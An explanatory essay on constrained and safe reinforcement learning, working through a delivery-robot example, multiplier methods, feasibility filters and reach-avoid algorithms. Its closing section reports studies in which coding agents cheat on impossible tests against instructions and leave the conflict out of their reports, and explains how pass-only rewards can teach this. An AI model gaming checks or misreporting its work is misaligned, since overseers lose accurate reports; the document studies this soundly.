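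In the yard, let the reward be the goal probability, with $d = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.06$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0.03. Leaving out the constant $\lambda d$, Detour scores $1 - \lambda$ and Ledge scores 0.8, so the robot first takes the detour. This puts it 0.5 over budget, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.03 per update. At $\lambda = 0.21$, Detour scores 0.79 and the robot switches to the ledge. It is now 0.5 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.18 and the robot returns to the detour.

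From then on, the policy alternates between always taking the detour and always taking the ledge. Averaged over many updates, this is exactly the half-and-half policy, but stopping the training at any particular update leaves a robot that always takes the same route. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) avoid this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* by mixing the policies from many updates.

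### When the multiplier never stops rising

If the yard's ledge is closed and a waiting robot blocks the entrance, no policy meets the budget of 0.5 violations. Blocking the entrance counts as 0.6 of a violation, so Wait averages 0.6, while Detour averages 1 and Direct averages 3.

Detour scores $1 - \lambda$ and Wait scores $-0.6\lambda$, so the robot takes the detour until $\lambda$ reaches 2.5, then waits. Waiting averages 0.6 violations, which is still over the budget of 0.5, so $\lambda$ continues to rise and the robot never goes back to the detour. It makes no deliveries, although the designer asked for as many as possible within the budget.

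The same thing happens whenever the lowest achievable cost $c_{\min}$ is above $d$. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(c_{\min} - d)$, so after $k$ updates

$$\lambda_k \ge k\,\eta\,(c_{\min} - d)$$

which has no upper limit. Take any policy that earns $G$ more reward than another but has $\Delta$ more expected violations. It loses the comparison once $\lambda$ is above $G/\Delta$, and $\lambda$ eventually passes that value whatever $G$ is. Only the policies with the fewest violations remain, and reward can at most break ties between them. This is the safety-first ranking, although the designer never chose it.

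In practice, training may not even break the ties. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, an error of 0.01 in the estimated number of violations changes a policy's score by 10, which is ten times the value of a guaranteed delivery.

The designer can also make both demands constraints. In the original yard, suppose the robot minimises its steps, subject to a goal probability of at least 0.95 and at most 0.5 expected violations. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and both multipliers rise forever, so the step count stops mattering. The robot ends up switching between Detour and Ledge. If it takes the detour in a share $x$ of runs, it is over its violation budget by $x - 0.5$ and short of its delivery target by $0.15 - 0.2x$.

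An extra run on the detour adds one violation and 0.2 deliveries, so the switching continues only if the violation multiplier grows 0.2 times as fast as the delivery multiplier:

$$\eta_{\text{violations}}\,(x - 0.5) = 0.2\,\eta_{\text{deliveries}}\,(0.15 - 0.2x)$$

With equal learning rates, $x$ is about 0.51, which gives 0.51 violations and a goal probability of 0.90. If the delivery multiplier learns 100 times as fast, $x$ is 0.7, with 0.7 violations and a goal probability of 0.94. The learning rates therefore affect the trade-off between violations and deliveries, even when someone chooses them to make training stable.

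Convergence proofs usually exclude budgets that cannot be met. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) assume that some policy stays below the budget by a margin. Liu and colleagues call the largest such margin the Slater constant $\zeta$. To find a nearly optimal policy with no overrun, their method needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\zeta^2$, so halving the margin quadruples that number. If they allow a small overrun, the bound no longer depends on $\zeta$. A budget of zero leaves no margin, because no policy has a negative number of violations. These assumptions therefore fail for a zero budget even in a yard with a safe ledge.

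A zero budget also means that the multiplier can only go up during training, as Wagner and colleagues point out, because cost can't fall below the limit. Each violation by a half-trained robot permanently raises the penalty.

### Caps, looser budgets and recovery steps

A cap on the multiplier stops it from growing without limit. Belouadah and colleagues keep $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ in their analysis. For a fixed policy that exceeds the budget, the optimal multiplier is then $\lambda_{\max}$, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If no policy meets the budget, $\lambda$ therefore settles at $\lambda_{\max}$ and the method becomes a fixed penalty. In the yard with the blocked entrance, the robot keeps taking the detour under a cap of 2 but waits under a cap of 3.

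*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a capped multiplier with a budget of 0.01 on three simulated control tasks, in which the agent also chose how long to wait between actions. On a pendulum, the best saved version had a violation rate of 8%, and the final version had 43%, with very large differences between training runs. On a quadrotor, the rates were 35% and 59%. On a cart balancing a pole, the best version had almost no violations, but many episodes of the final version ended early, which the average cost did not reflect. An alternative that overrode unsafe actions had no violations on any task, so the budget could probably be met, even though the capped multiplier failed to enforce it.

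Another remedy is to loosen the budget. In the yard with the blocked entrance, raising $d$ from 0.5 to 1 takes the robot from no deliveries to a delivery on every run. Loosening helped less when Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for ten existing methods. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined. The right amount of slack also varies widely by task. They estimate that learning needs a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on one pushing task and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit.

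*Constrained Policy Optimization* presents CPO, an algorithm that changes the policy only slightly at each update. If no policy within that small range meets the violation budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces violations as fast as possible. When no policy at all can meet the budget, every update is a recovery step, so CPO focuses on minimising violations from the start instead of shifting towards that goal over many updates.

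Recovery can also cause lasting harm when the budget can be met. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for entering a second state, where one action may cause a violation and the other is safe. The right behaviour is to enter and choose the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes chooses the unsafe one, entering more often means more violations, so CPO never makes entry more likely, even if the agent starts out entering in only 10% of runs.

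Their own method, SB-TRPO, demands only part of the possible improvement. If $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current cost and $c_k^*$ the lowest cost within reach of one update, the next policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

and maximises reward among the policies that do. With a current cost of 10, a reachable minimum of 6 and $\beta = 0.75$, the next policy may cost up to 7. The rest of the permitted change can go towards the task. Such a policy always exists, so no recovery step is necessary.

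Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO reaches the lowest possible cost, even if that is above zero, and for $\beta$ below 1 also the highest reward among the policies with that cost. This fixes the problem of getting stuck before reaching the lowest cost. SB-TRPO still aims for the lowest cost, however, so in the yard with the blocked entrance it would also end up waiting.

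Another option is to keep a fallback policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches to one whenever its update has no solution, and proves that every policy it uses is safe. The proof requires a policy that already meets the limits, so it doesn't apply when none exists.

### A budget that the agent can see

Sauté RL replaces the limit on the average with a limit on every run. Like the early-termination method with a running total, it makes the budget part of the state. If $z_t$ is the budget left before step $t$ and $l_t$ is the safety cost of that step, then

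$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for safety, which Sootla and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. The task cost stays as it was while $z_t \ge 0$ and becomes infinite once $z_t$ is negative. With a budget of 0.5, one violation is too many, so the half-and-half robot is no longer acceptable, and the best goal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

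Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. If every policy has some chance of going over, they all have infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

Training can't use infinity, so in practice each step after the budget runs out gets a large finite penalty $n$. This makes it possible to rank the policies again, but the ranking may be undesirable. Suppose the ledge is closed, waiting is forbidden and $d = 0.5$. If each normal step has a penalty of 1, Direct gets 1 for its first step and $n$ for each of the other three, for a total of $1 + 3n$. Detour goes over budget on step 5 and has five steps left, so its total is $5 + 5n$. The robot therefore takes Direct for every $n$ and breaks the rule three times instead of once, because further violations add no penalty after the budget is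 gone. Lagrangian training would have led to Detour here.

In their double-pendulum experiments, Sootla and colleagues used $n = 200$ with a budget of 40. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 slightly reduced the number of runs far over budget, but the number rose slightly again at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute this rise to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1.

On a simpler pendulum task, they added this change to three standard training algorithms, and all the test runs stayed within the budget. Test runs can't establish their claim that these policies are safe with probability 1, since even 500 runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task in Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget. Most runs earned as much reward as a Lagrangian method's runs, but in a few the robot put safety ahead of the task, which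 lowered the average.

When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the agent's inputs on the double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at balancing.

### Trials at a budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The other methods all had a cost limit of 0. The table gives some results for a task in which a simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards.

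| Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| P3O, whose multiplier rises to a cap | 0.05 | 36 | 64% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO, which also has recovery steps | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CUP, which projects each update towards the budget | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

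The safest methods in this table hardly did the task. The paper reports rewards rather than completion rates, but a robot with a negative average reward can't have reached many goals.

The pattern holds for all four tasks that involve reaching goals or pushing an object. Other methods had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO in 16 of 40 comparisons. In 13 of those 16, their reward was negative, and in the other three it was at most about a seventh of SB-TRPO's. So in these trials, an agent with a lower cost than SB-TRPO had almost always failed at most of the task. Several other agents had negative rewards and higher costs than SB-TRPO.

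A zero budget did little harm when the task and the rule were easier to combine. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO both avoided violations in nearly every episode and earned rewards of 860 and 880, respectively.

These budgets were strict but probably not impossible to meet, since a robot that never moved would presumably have had no violations. The trials therefore show how training performs under a zero limit, but not what happens when every policy exceeds the limit. SB-TRPO had a violation in roughly a fifth to a third of episodes on the four harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute these violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards when the robot is in use.

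CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, aims to bring an agent back within its budget faster. While the agent is over budget, CSPO adds an extra penalty to $\lambda$. This penalty grows with the overrun and shrinks when small changes to the policy have a large effect on cost. If no policy met the budget, the extra penalty would never switch off.

The main experiments used a limit of 25, so they provide little evidence about budgets near zero. On a task similar to the one in the table, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO with a multiplier earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. After going over budget, CSPO needed an average of 3.1 rounds of training to get back under, compared with 7.1. On a running robot, however, another method earned 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO earned 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues also tried stricter limits on one navigation task and report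 that training remained stable.

Even with a limit of 25, some agents stayed within it largely by neglecting the task. When steering a car to goals, a method that smooths the changes in its multiplier earned a reward of 6.2 at a cost of 24.6, while CSPO earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. When the car had to press buttons instead, the same method earned −1.4 at a cost of 32.7, so it neither did the task nor stayed within the budget.

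## States where safety is already lost

A violation budget applies to all runs together. Suppose the budget is zero, and in one run out of a hundred the delivery robot starts in the middle of the closed part. No policy can meet the budget, so a single Lagrange multiplier keeps rising without limit. The safety penalty can then outweigh the task reward in the other 99 runs, where the robot could have obeyed the rule and still delivered the parcel.

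Some methods avoid this by estimating, for each state, whether any policy could still prevent all future violations. They give the agent a different objective depending on the answer.

### The worst violation still to come

These methods start from a harm function $h(s)$, which is positive when state $s$ breaks the rule and larger for worse violations. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measure a policy by the highest harm that it ever reaches. The safety value function is the lowest such peak that any policy can achieve:

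$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \sup_{k \ge 0} h(s_k), \qquad V_h^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} V_h^{\pi}(s)$$

Here "sup" is the maximum over a run that may never end. The feasible set contains every state with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, from which some policy can avoid all future violations. From a state outside this set, no policy can avoid them all, just as no policy can complete the task from a dead end. The irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues describe all lie outside the feasible set.

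If outcomes are certain and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the function satisfies its own Bellman equation:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a} V_h^*\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The usual Bellman equation adds the present cost to the future cost. This one takes the larger of the two, because it tracks the highest cost at any one time rather than the total. A learning agent doesn't know $f$, so it estimates a value $Q_h(s,a)$ for each action.

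Inside the feasible set, the agent's objective is then to maximise its return among policies with $V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0$. Outside the set, its objective is to minimise $V_h^{\pi}(s)$, regardless of the task.

### A car that can't stop in time

A car is 20 metres from a concrete barrier, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Let $h$ be the impact speed when the car hits the barrier and −1 at all other times. If the car brakes fully from speed $v$, it stops in time when $v^2$ is at most 320 and otherwise hits the barrier at $\sqrt{v^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20}$. The feasible set at this distance therefore includes speeds up to about 17.9 m/s.

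| Speed now | Stopping distance | Impact speed with full braking | Impact speed without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s | 18.1 m | no impact | 17 m/s |
| 18 m/s | 20.3 m | 2 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 39.1 m | 17.5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| 35 m/s | 76.6 m | 30.1 m/s | 35 m/s |

At 17 m/s, the car can travel another 1.9 metres before it has to brake. At 18 m/s, a crash is certain, but braking reduces it to a bump. At 25 m/s, braking still removes about half of the impact energy.

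Now let $h$ be 1 for a crash at any speed. At 18 m/s and above, every action leads to a peak harm of 1, so braking, coasting and accelerating tie. Adding a small reward for speed to the objective breaks the tie, and the car accelerates into the barrier. Limiting the probability of a crash doesn't help, since the probability is 1 whatever the car does. The safety-first utility of Shakerinava and colleagues has the same problem, because it gives every unsafe run the same score.

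### Peak harm or total harm

An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), used the two-part objective with peak harm. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this objective lets an agent accumulate any number of violations as long as none is worse than the peak.

If a robot starts in the closed part of the yard, where each step has a harm of 1, its peak harm is 1 whether it leaves at once or stays there forever. The objective therefore gives it no reason to leave.

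Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, minimises the discounted sum of harm instead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a harm of 1 per unsafe step, staying unsafe forever gives a total of 100, while leaving after one step gives 1. They prove that in a problem without randomness, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can.

A sum can favour a short, severe violation over a long, mild one. For example, a harm of 10 for one step has a lower total than a harm of 1 for 15 steps. This preference is right for a radiation dose, but probably wrong for pressing against a person.

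With random outcomes, a state is rarely simply feasible or infeasible. RESPO therefore estimates $\phi^*(s)$, the probability that the safest policy will still commit a violation, and uses it as a weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_r^{\pi}(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) - V_c^{\pi}(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big]$$

Here $V_c^{\pi}$ is the discounted sum of harm, and a further constraint requires it to be zero with probability $1 - \phi^*(s)$. If the safest policy has a 20% chance of a violation, reward gets a weight of 0.8 and harm a weight of 0.2. The objective therefore shifts gradually between reward and harm instead of switching at a sharp boundary. Ganai and colleagues report high rewards with few or no violations on several sets of simulated robot tasks.

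### Switching to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy that only maximises reward and a recovery policy that minimises $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, a learned estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation. At every step, the task policy proposes an action, and the robot takes it if the action's estimated risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

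If the training data recorded the recovery action, the task policy would not learn what its own proposal led to and might keep making it. The algorithm therefore stores each outcome under the action the task policy proposed, as if that action had caused it. It also pretrains the risk estimate on recorded violations, so the robot needs to commit fewer of its own.

On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best of five methods. It was 3 times more efficient on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

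Despite its name, the method teaches a robot to avoid violations, not to recover from them. An episode ends when a violation occurs, so the robot learns nothing about what to do afterwards. The risk estimate also doesn't include how severe a violation is. For the car at 25 m/s, the undiscounted risk is 1 for every action, so minimizing it doesn't favor braking. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, also separate a regular controller from an emergency one, but they assume that some emergency control meets the safety requirement, and none does for this car.

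### FAITH and the least harmful action

FAITH, short for "feasibility-aware safety-filtered RL for high-dimensional systems", has no switch. A neural network, the filter, adjusts every action that the task policy proposes. If $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed action and $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the one the robot carries out, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big]_+$$

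where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. If the proposed action is safe, the filter can leave it unchanged and both terms are 0. If it isn't, a large $\lambda$ moves the robot to the nearest safe action. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for all of them, and a large $\lambda$ makes the filter choose one close to the lowest predicted peak harm.

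Zhang and colleagues show that if the filter minimises this formula perfectly, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most the squared width of the action range, divided by $\lambda$. For an accelerator that goes from −1 to 1, the width is 2, so with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the excess is at most 0.004.

The task policy trains only on reward, but it trains with the filter in place, so it can learn to work with the filtered actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, the best task policy reaches the highest return possible without a violation. When the policy did not train through the filter, the return fell and some runs from feasible states became unsafe.

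The filter still depends on a finite penalty, $\lambda$, which has to be large because a single action usually has little effect on peak harm. Suppose the task policy proposes full throttle (1), only full braking (−1) is safe, and each unit of acceleration adds 0.01 to the predicted harm. Near full braking, the first term of the formula grows at a rate of 4 per unit of additional braking, so the filter brakes fully only if $0.01\lambda \ge 4$, or $\lambda \ge 400$. In one of the paper's simulations, halving the maximum $\lambda$ left 99.99% of runs from feasible states safe, but cutting it to a quarter left only 0.01% safe.

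That simulation is similar to the car example. An object moves along a line, accelerates by at most 1 in either direction and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but it earns the most reward 2 units away. If it starts at 0.9 and moves outward at speed 1, it can't stop before 1.4, so the lowest possible peak harm is 0.4. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were infeasible. From these, FAITH's average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as for a controller calculated from the exact equations. An ordinary agent with a large fixed penalty matched this, so a filter isn't necessary just to minimise harm. But from feasible starts, FAITH earned the highest return of the learned methods in the main comparison that had no violations.

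The objection to peak harm also applies to FAITH. Once the object has come to rest at 1.4, its peak harm is 0.4 whether it stays or returns. All actions that don't move it further out have the same predicted harm, so according to the formula, the filter leaves the choice among them to the task policy, which earns more reward by keeping the object outside.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk near a region that represents a person. They measured harm by how far any part of the robot reached into the region, and falling over didn't count as a violation. When nothing disturbed the robot, it stayed safe in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. In a harder test, each run began with a push.

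| Controller | Runs without a violation | Return | Average peak harm in runs where every method failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.5% | 123 | 0.253 |
| Simplified filter, strictest setting | 84.5% | 116 | 0.172 |
| FAITH | 85.5% | 80 | 0.153 |

The simplified filter treats the robot as a single moving point and corrects only its commanded velocity. Compared with this filter, FAITH had about one percentage point more safe runs but nearly a third less return, because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person. This is the right trade if the objective ranks safety first.

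The evidence that FAITH reduces harm here is weaker than in the simulation on a line. FAITH's lead in the last column is small compared with the variation between runs, and nobody knows which of those violations were unavoidable. The measure also leaves out the force of an impact, so a robot that falls hard with one hand slightly inside the region scores better than one that leans in gently but further. On a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, the same controller kept its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but Zhang and colleagues give no statistics for these trials.

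### Learning the boundary from recorded runs

An agent can also learn both objectives without trial and error. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train an agent called FOCAL on a fixed set of recorded runs. They first estimate from the data which states are feasible. Training then pushes the policy towards more reward in feasible states and less predicted harm in infeasible ones, while keeping it close to the recorded actions in both. Because each recorded step is used to improve either reward or safety, the designer doesn't need to choose a weight between them.

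The policy turns a random input, the latent variable, into an action. As the estimated danger rises, FOCAL draws this input from a narrower range, so the robot behaves more predictably near a violation. FOCAL then uses the learned values to filter the candidate actions.

However, the harm function has only two values, −1 for a state without a cost and 25 for any state with one. By itself, it gives the car no reason to brake. Discounting complicates this, because FOCAL learns from the rule

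$$V_h(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If a violation is certain in $T$ steps, this works out to $26\gamma^T - 1$, which falls as $T$ grows. The agent therefore has a reason to postpone a violation but not to soften it. Braking from 25 m/s happens to do both, since the car reaches the barrier after 0.94 seconds instead of 0.8. But a car that could hit a hedge now or a wall a second later would choose the wall.

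The same formula shows why the larger value is 25 and not 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate drops below zero once the violation is 325 steps away, and the method then treats the state as feasible even though the violation is unavoidable. With 1 instead of 25, the same error would start at 69 steps.

Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every task they tried from DSRL, a standard collection of recorded runs, and that its returns were competitive with or higher than those of other methods. Because a cost limit applies to the total cost, these results don't show how severe the remaining violations were.

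### Reaching the goal safely, then cheaply

None of these objectives requires the agent to finish its task, because the task appears only as reward. A minimum-cost reach-avoid problem requires the agent to both reach the goal and avoid unsafe states, and minimizes cost only among policies that do both. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) proposes RC-PPO, an algorithm for this problem.

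It adds two numbers to the ordinary state $x$. The flag $y$ is −1 at first and becomes 1 forever once the agent enters an unsafe state. The allowance $z$ starts at a chosen value $z_0$ and shrinks by the cost of each step. If $g(x)$ is zero or less only at the goal, and $C$ is a positive constant, the agent has succeeded when

$$\hat g(x,y,z) = \max\{g(x),\; C y,\; -z\} \le 0$$

This holds only if the agent is at the goal, has never been unsafe and has stayed within its budget. A policy's value is the lowest $\hat g$ it reaches during the run.

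RC-PPO assumes that outcomes are certain, so suppose that the ledge in the yard now always works. With $z_0 = 6$, the robot that takes the ledge succeeds because it arrives with its allowance just used up and its flag still at −1. With $z_0 = 5$, it exceeds the allowance by one step. Direct needs only 4 steps, but it fails because its flag is 1. The lowest allowance that works is therefore 6, and the best policy is Ledge. RC-PPO first trains one policy that takes $z_0$ as an input, then finds the lowest workable value by repeatedly halving the range.

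So and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks and report cumulative costs up to 57% lower than those of existing methods, with similar rates of reaching the goal without ever being unsafe. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, the agent learned to build up momentum by swinging it back and forth, which took longer but used less energy.

They also argue that a weighted sum of reward and cost can't solve such problems in general. In their example, an agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or another with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal with a reward of 20 and a cost of 30, or give up with no reward and no cost. The lowest-cost policy that always reaches a goal takes the lower-cost goal from A and goes to the goal from B. If $w$ is the weight on cost, the agent makes the right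 choice at A only when $w$ is above 1, and at B only when $w$ is below 2/3, so no single weight gives the right choice at both.

But this depends on the two goals at A having different rewards. If every goal had a reward of 20, any $w$ between 0 and 2/3 would give the right policy, just as a large enough failure cost does in the yard. The experiments by So and colleagues are better evidence. They trained a standard algorithm with many combinations of goal reward, failure penalty and cost weight, and none matched both RC-PPO's reach rate and its cost.

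### When safe arrival is uncertain

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to random outcomes. The designer chooses a threshold $p$. From states where some policy can reach the goal without a violation with probability at least $p$, the agent minimises cost among the policies that do. From all other states, it maximises that probability. In the original yard, Ledge is the only policy that can arrive safely, and it does so with probability 0.8. The robot takes Ledge at $p = 0.5$ because it meets the threshold, and at $p = 0.9$ because no policy meets the threshold and Ledge has the highest probability of arriving safely.

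When no policy can meet the threshold, this objective gives all failures the same value. Suppose one action gets the robot to its destination safely 11% of the time and otherwise causes a violation, while another gets it there safely 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it stuck but harmless. The agent takes the first action, which on average causes 89 violations in 100 runs for one extra delivery.

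The algorithm, RAPCPO, also has to correct for discounting. A success after $T$ steps counts as $\gamma^T$, so with $\gamma = 0.999$, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time after 700 steps appears to succeed about 45% of the time. At $p = 0.5$, RAPCPO would put the starting state in the wrong group. It therefore divides its estimate by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. The result is more accurate but no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability.

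A simulated hopping robot with random errors in its movements hardly moved when the threshold $p$ was 0. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 led to high reach rates and moderate costs. From 0.8 upwards, costs rose sharply and the reach rate barely improved.

Pan and colleagues found that two of the rival methods, Sauté RL and CPPO, often kept their costs fairly low by staying in safe areas and not finishing the task. A low average cost can therefore make an agent look efficient when it has only left the task unfinished. The comparison put these methods at a disadvantage, though, because their cost budget was the average cost RAPCPO had achieved. Sauté RL applies its budget to every run, so even a policy as good as RAPCPO's would exceed it on any run that cost more than average.

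### When the robot is safe but can't deliver

If the owner closes the ledge again, the start of the yard is still in the feasible set, because the robot can wait there forever. FAITH and RESPO then restrict the robot to policies without violations, so it never delivers the parcel. This safety-first ranking comes from the objective these methods use inside the feasible set, not from the set itself. A designer who puts the task first could compute the same set and use it only to choose between routes that reach the door.

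The reach-avoid methods don't give a ranking here. For RC-PPO, no allowance works. Suppose $g$ is 4 at the start. If the robot waits, the lowest value of $\hat g$ is 4. If it takes Direct, $\hat g$ is 4 before the first step and at least as high afterwards, because the flag is now 1 and RC-PPO sets $C$ to the largest possible value of $g$. The lowest value is again 4, so waiting ties with Direct, which breaks the rule three times. This is a flaw that So and colleagues acknowledge. Wait, Direct and Detour also tie under the objective of Pan and colleagues, since none of them has any chance of arriving without a violation.

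Suppose someone pushes the robot into the middle of the closed strip on the direct route, equally far from both edges. It can go back to the start or on to the door with the same number of violations. RESPO's objective for infeasible states doesn't include the task, so the robot may turn back with the parcel even though delivering it would cause no more violations.

A designer can close both gaps by adding criteria that break the ties. After a push, adding goal probability is enough to send the robot on to the door. At the start with the ledge closed, the robot waits if the next criterion is fewest violations, but takes the detour if the next criterion is goal probability, followed by violations.

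## Language-model agents given tasks they cannot finish within the rules

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run commands. Its developers give it a task and some rules, and it may work for hours without anyone watching. If the agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule, it is in the same position as the delivery robot with the ledge closed. It can break the rule, or it can stop and tell the user why.

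### A reward for passing the check

Reinforcement learning for coding often relies on automatic checks. The model attempts a task many times, a program tests each result, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. This sets the penalty for failure at $F = 1$ and the penalty for each violation that the check misses at $w = 0$. In the yard, $w = 0$ lowers the total penalty for Direct to 4, so the robot goes straight through the closed part whenever $F$ is above 4.

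Suppose no honest attempt can pass, and the model makes 100 attempts. In 98 of them it fails or reports that the task is impossible, and in 2 it breaks a rule and passes. If passing earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.02. A typical training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with this average, so it makes the two rule-breaking attempts more likely and the other 98, including the honest reports, slightly less likely.

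Adding a violation cost helps only if the checker detects violations. If a rule-breaking attempt passes with probability $p$, and the checker detects the violation with probability $q$ and subtracts $w$, the expected reward is

$$p - q\,w$$

A report that the task is impossible earns 0, so with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the report is the better choice only when $w$ is above 50. Detection is difficult because, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *Truthgate*, the rewards for training coding agents often depend on files that the agents can change.

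This explains how a model could learn to break rules, but it doesn't prove that current models learned it this way. Outsiders can test only how the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave. They can't check what value of $w$ the companies used, or whether the companies rewarded honest reports, because the full reward designs haven't been published.

### Tests that contradict the specification

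*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents coding tasks that no correct program can pass. It adapts tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), and makes two versions of each. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, for example from 2 to 3, so that it contradicts the written specification. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input. Because a correct program fails either version, the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

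The benchmark has 103 puzzles and 349 repair tasks, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. The instructions in the main experiments were to follow the specification, to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to change the tests. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repair tasks.

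Models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy repair tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so a lack of ability doesn't by itself explain the cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the software even to cheat.

The rates for repair tasks are less exact than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 one-off and 66 conflicting repair tasks, about 16% and 19% of the total, because the benchmark's changes had broken their test files. Some of these files didn't compile, so those tasks didn't offer a clear choice between the specification and the tests.

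Cheating rates vary just as widely among newer models. On the puzzles, Ghosh found rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. The rate didn't simply rise or fall with capability, since Sonnet is the middle model of the three.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 easier tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Ozer and Nti told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

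| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. But Sonnet 5.5, which never cheated here, cheated on 43% of the one-off puzzles in Ghosh's tests. How often a model cheats therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

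In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the instructions gave two incompatible standards for success, but only 30% of the final reports explained this conflict clearly. This is evidence against the view that the agents made a reasonable guess about an ambiguous objective, because an agent guessing honestly would have had no reason to leave the conflict out. Kimi K3 comes closest to fitting that innocent explanation, since it usually told the user what it had done and asked for a corrected test.

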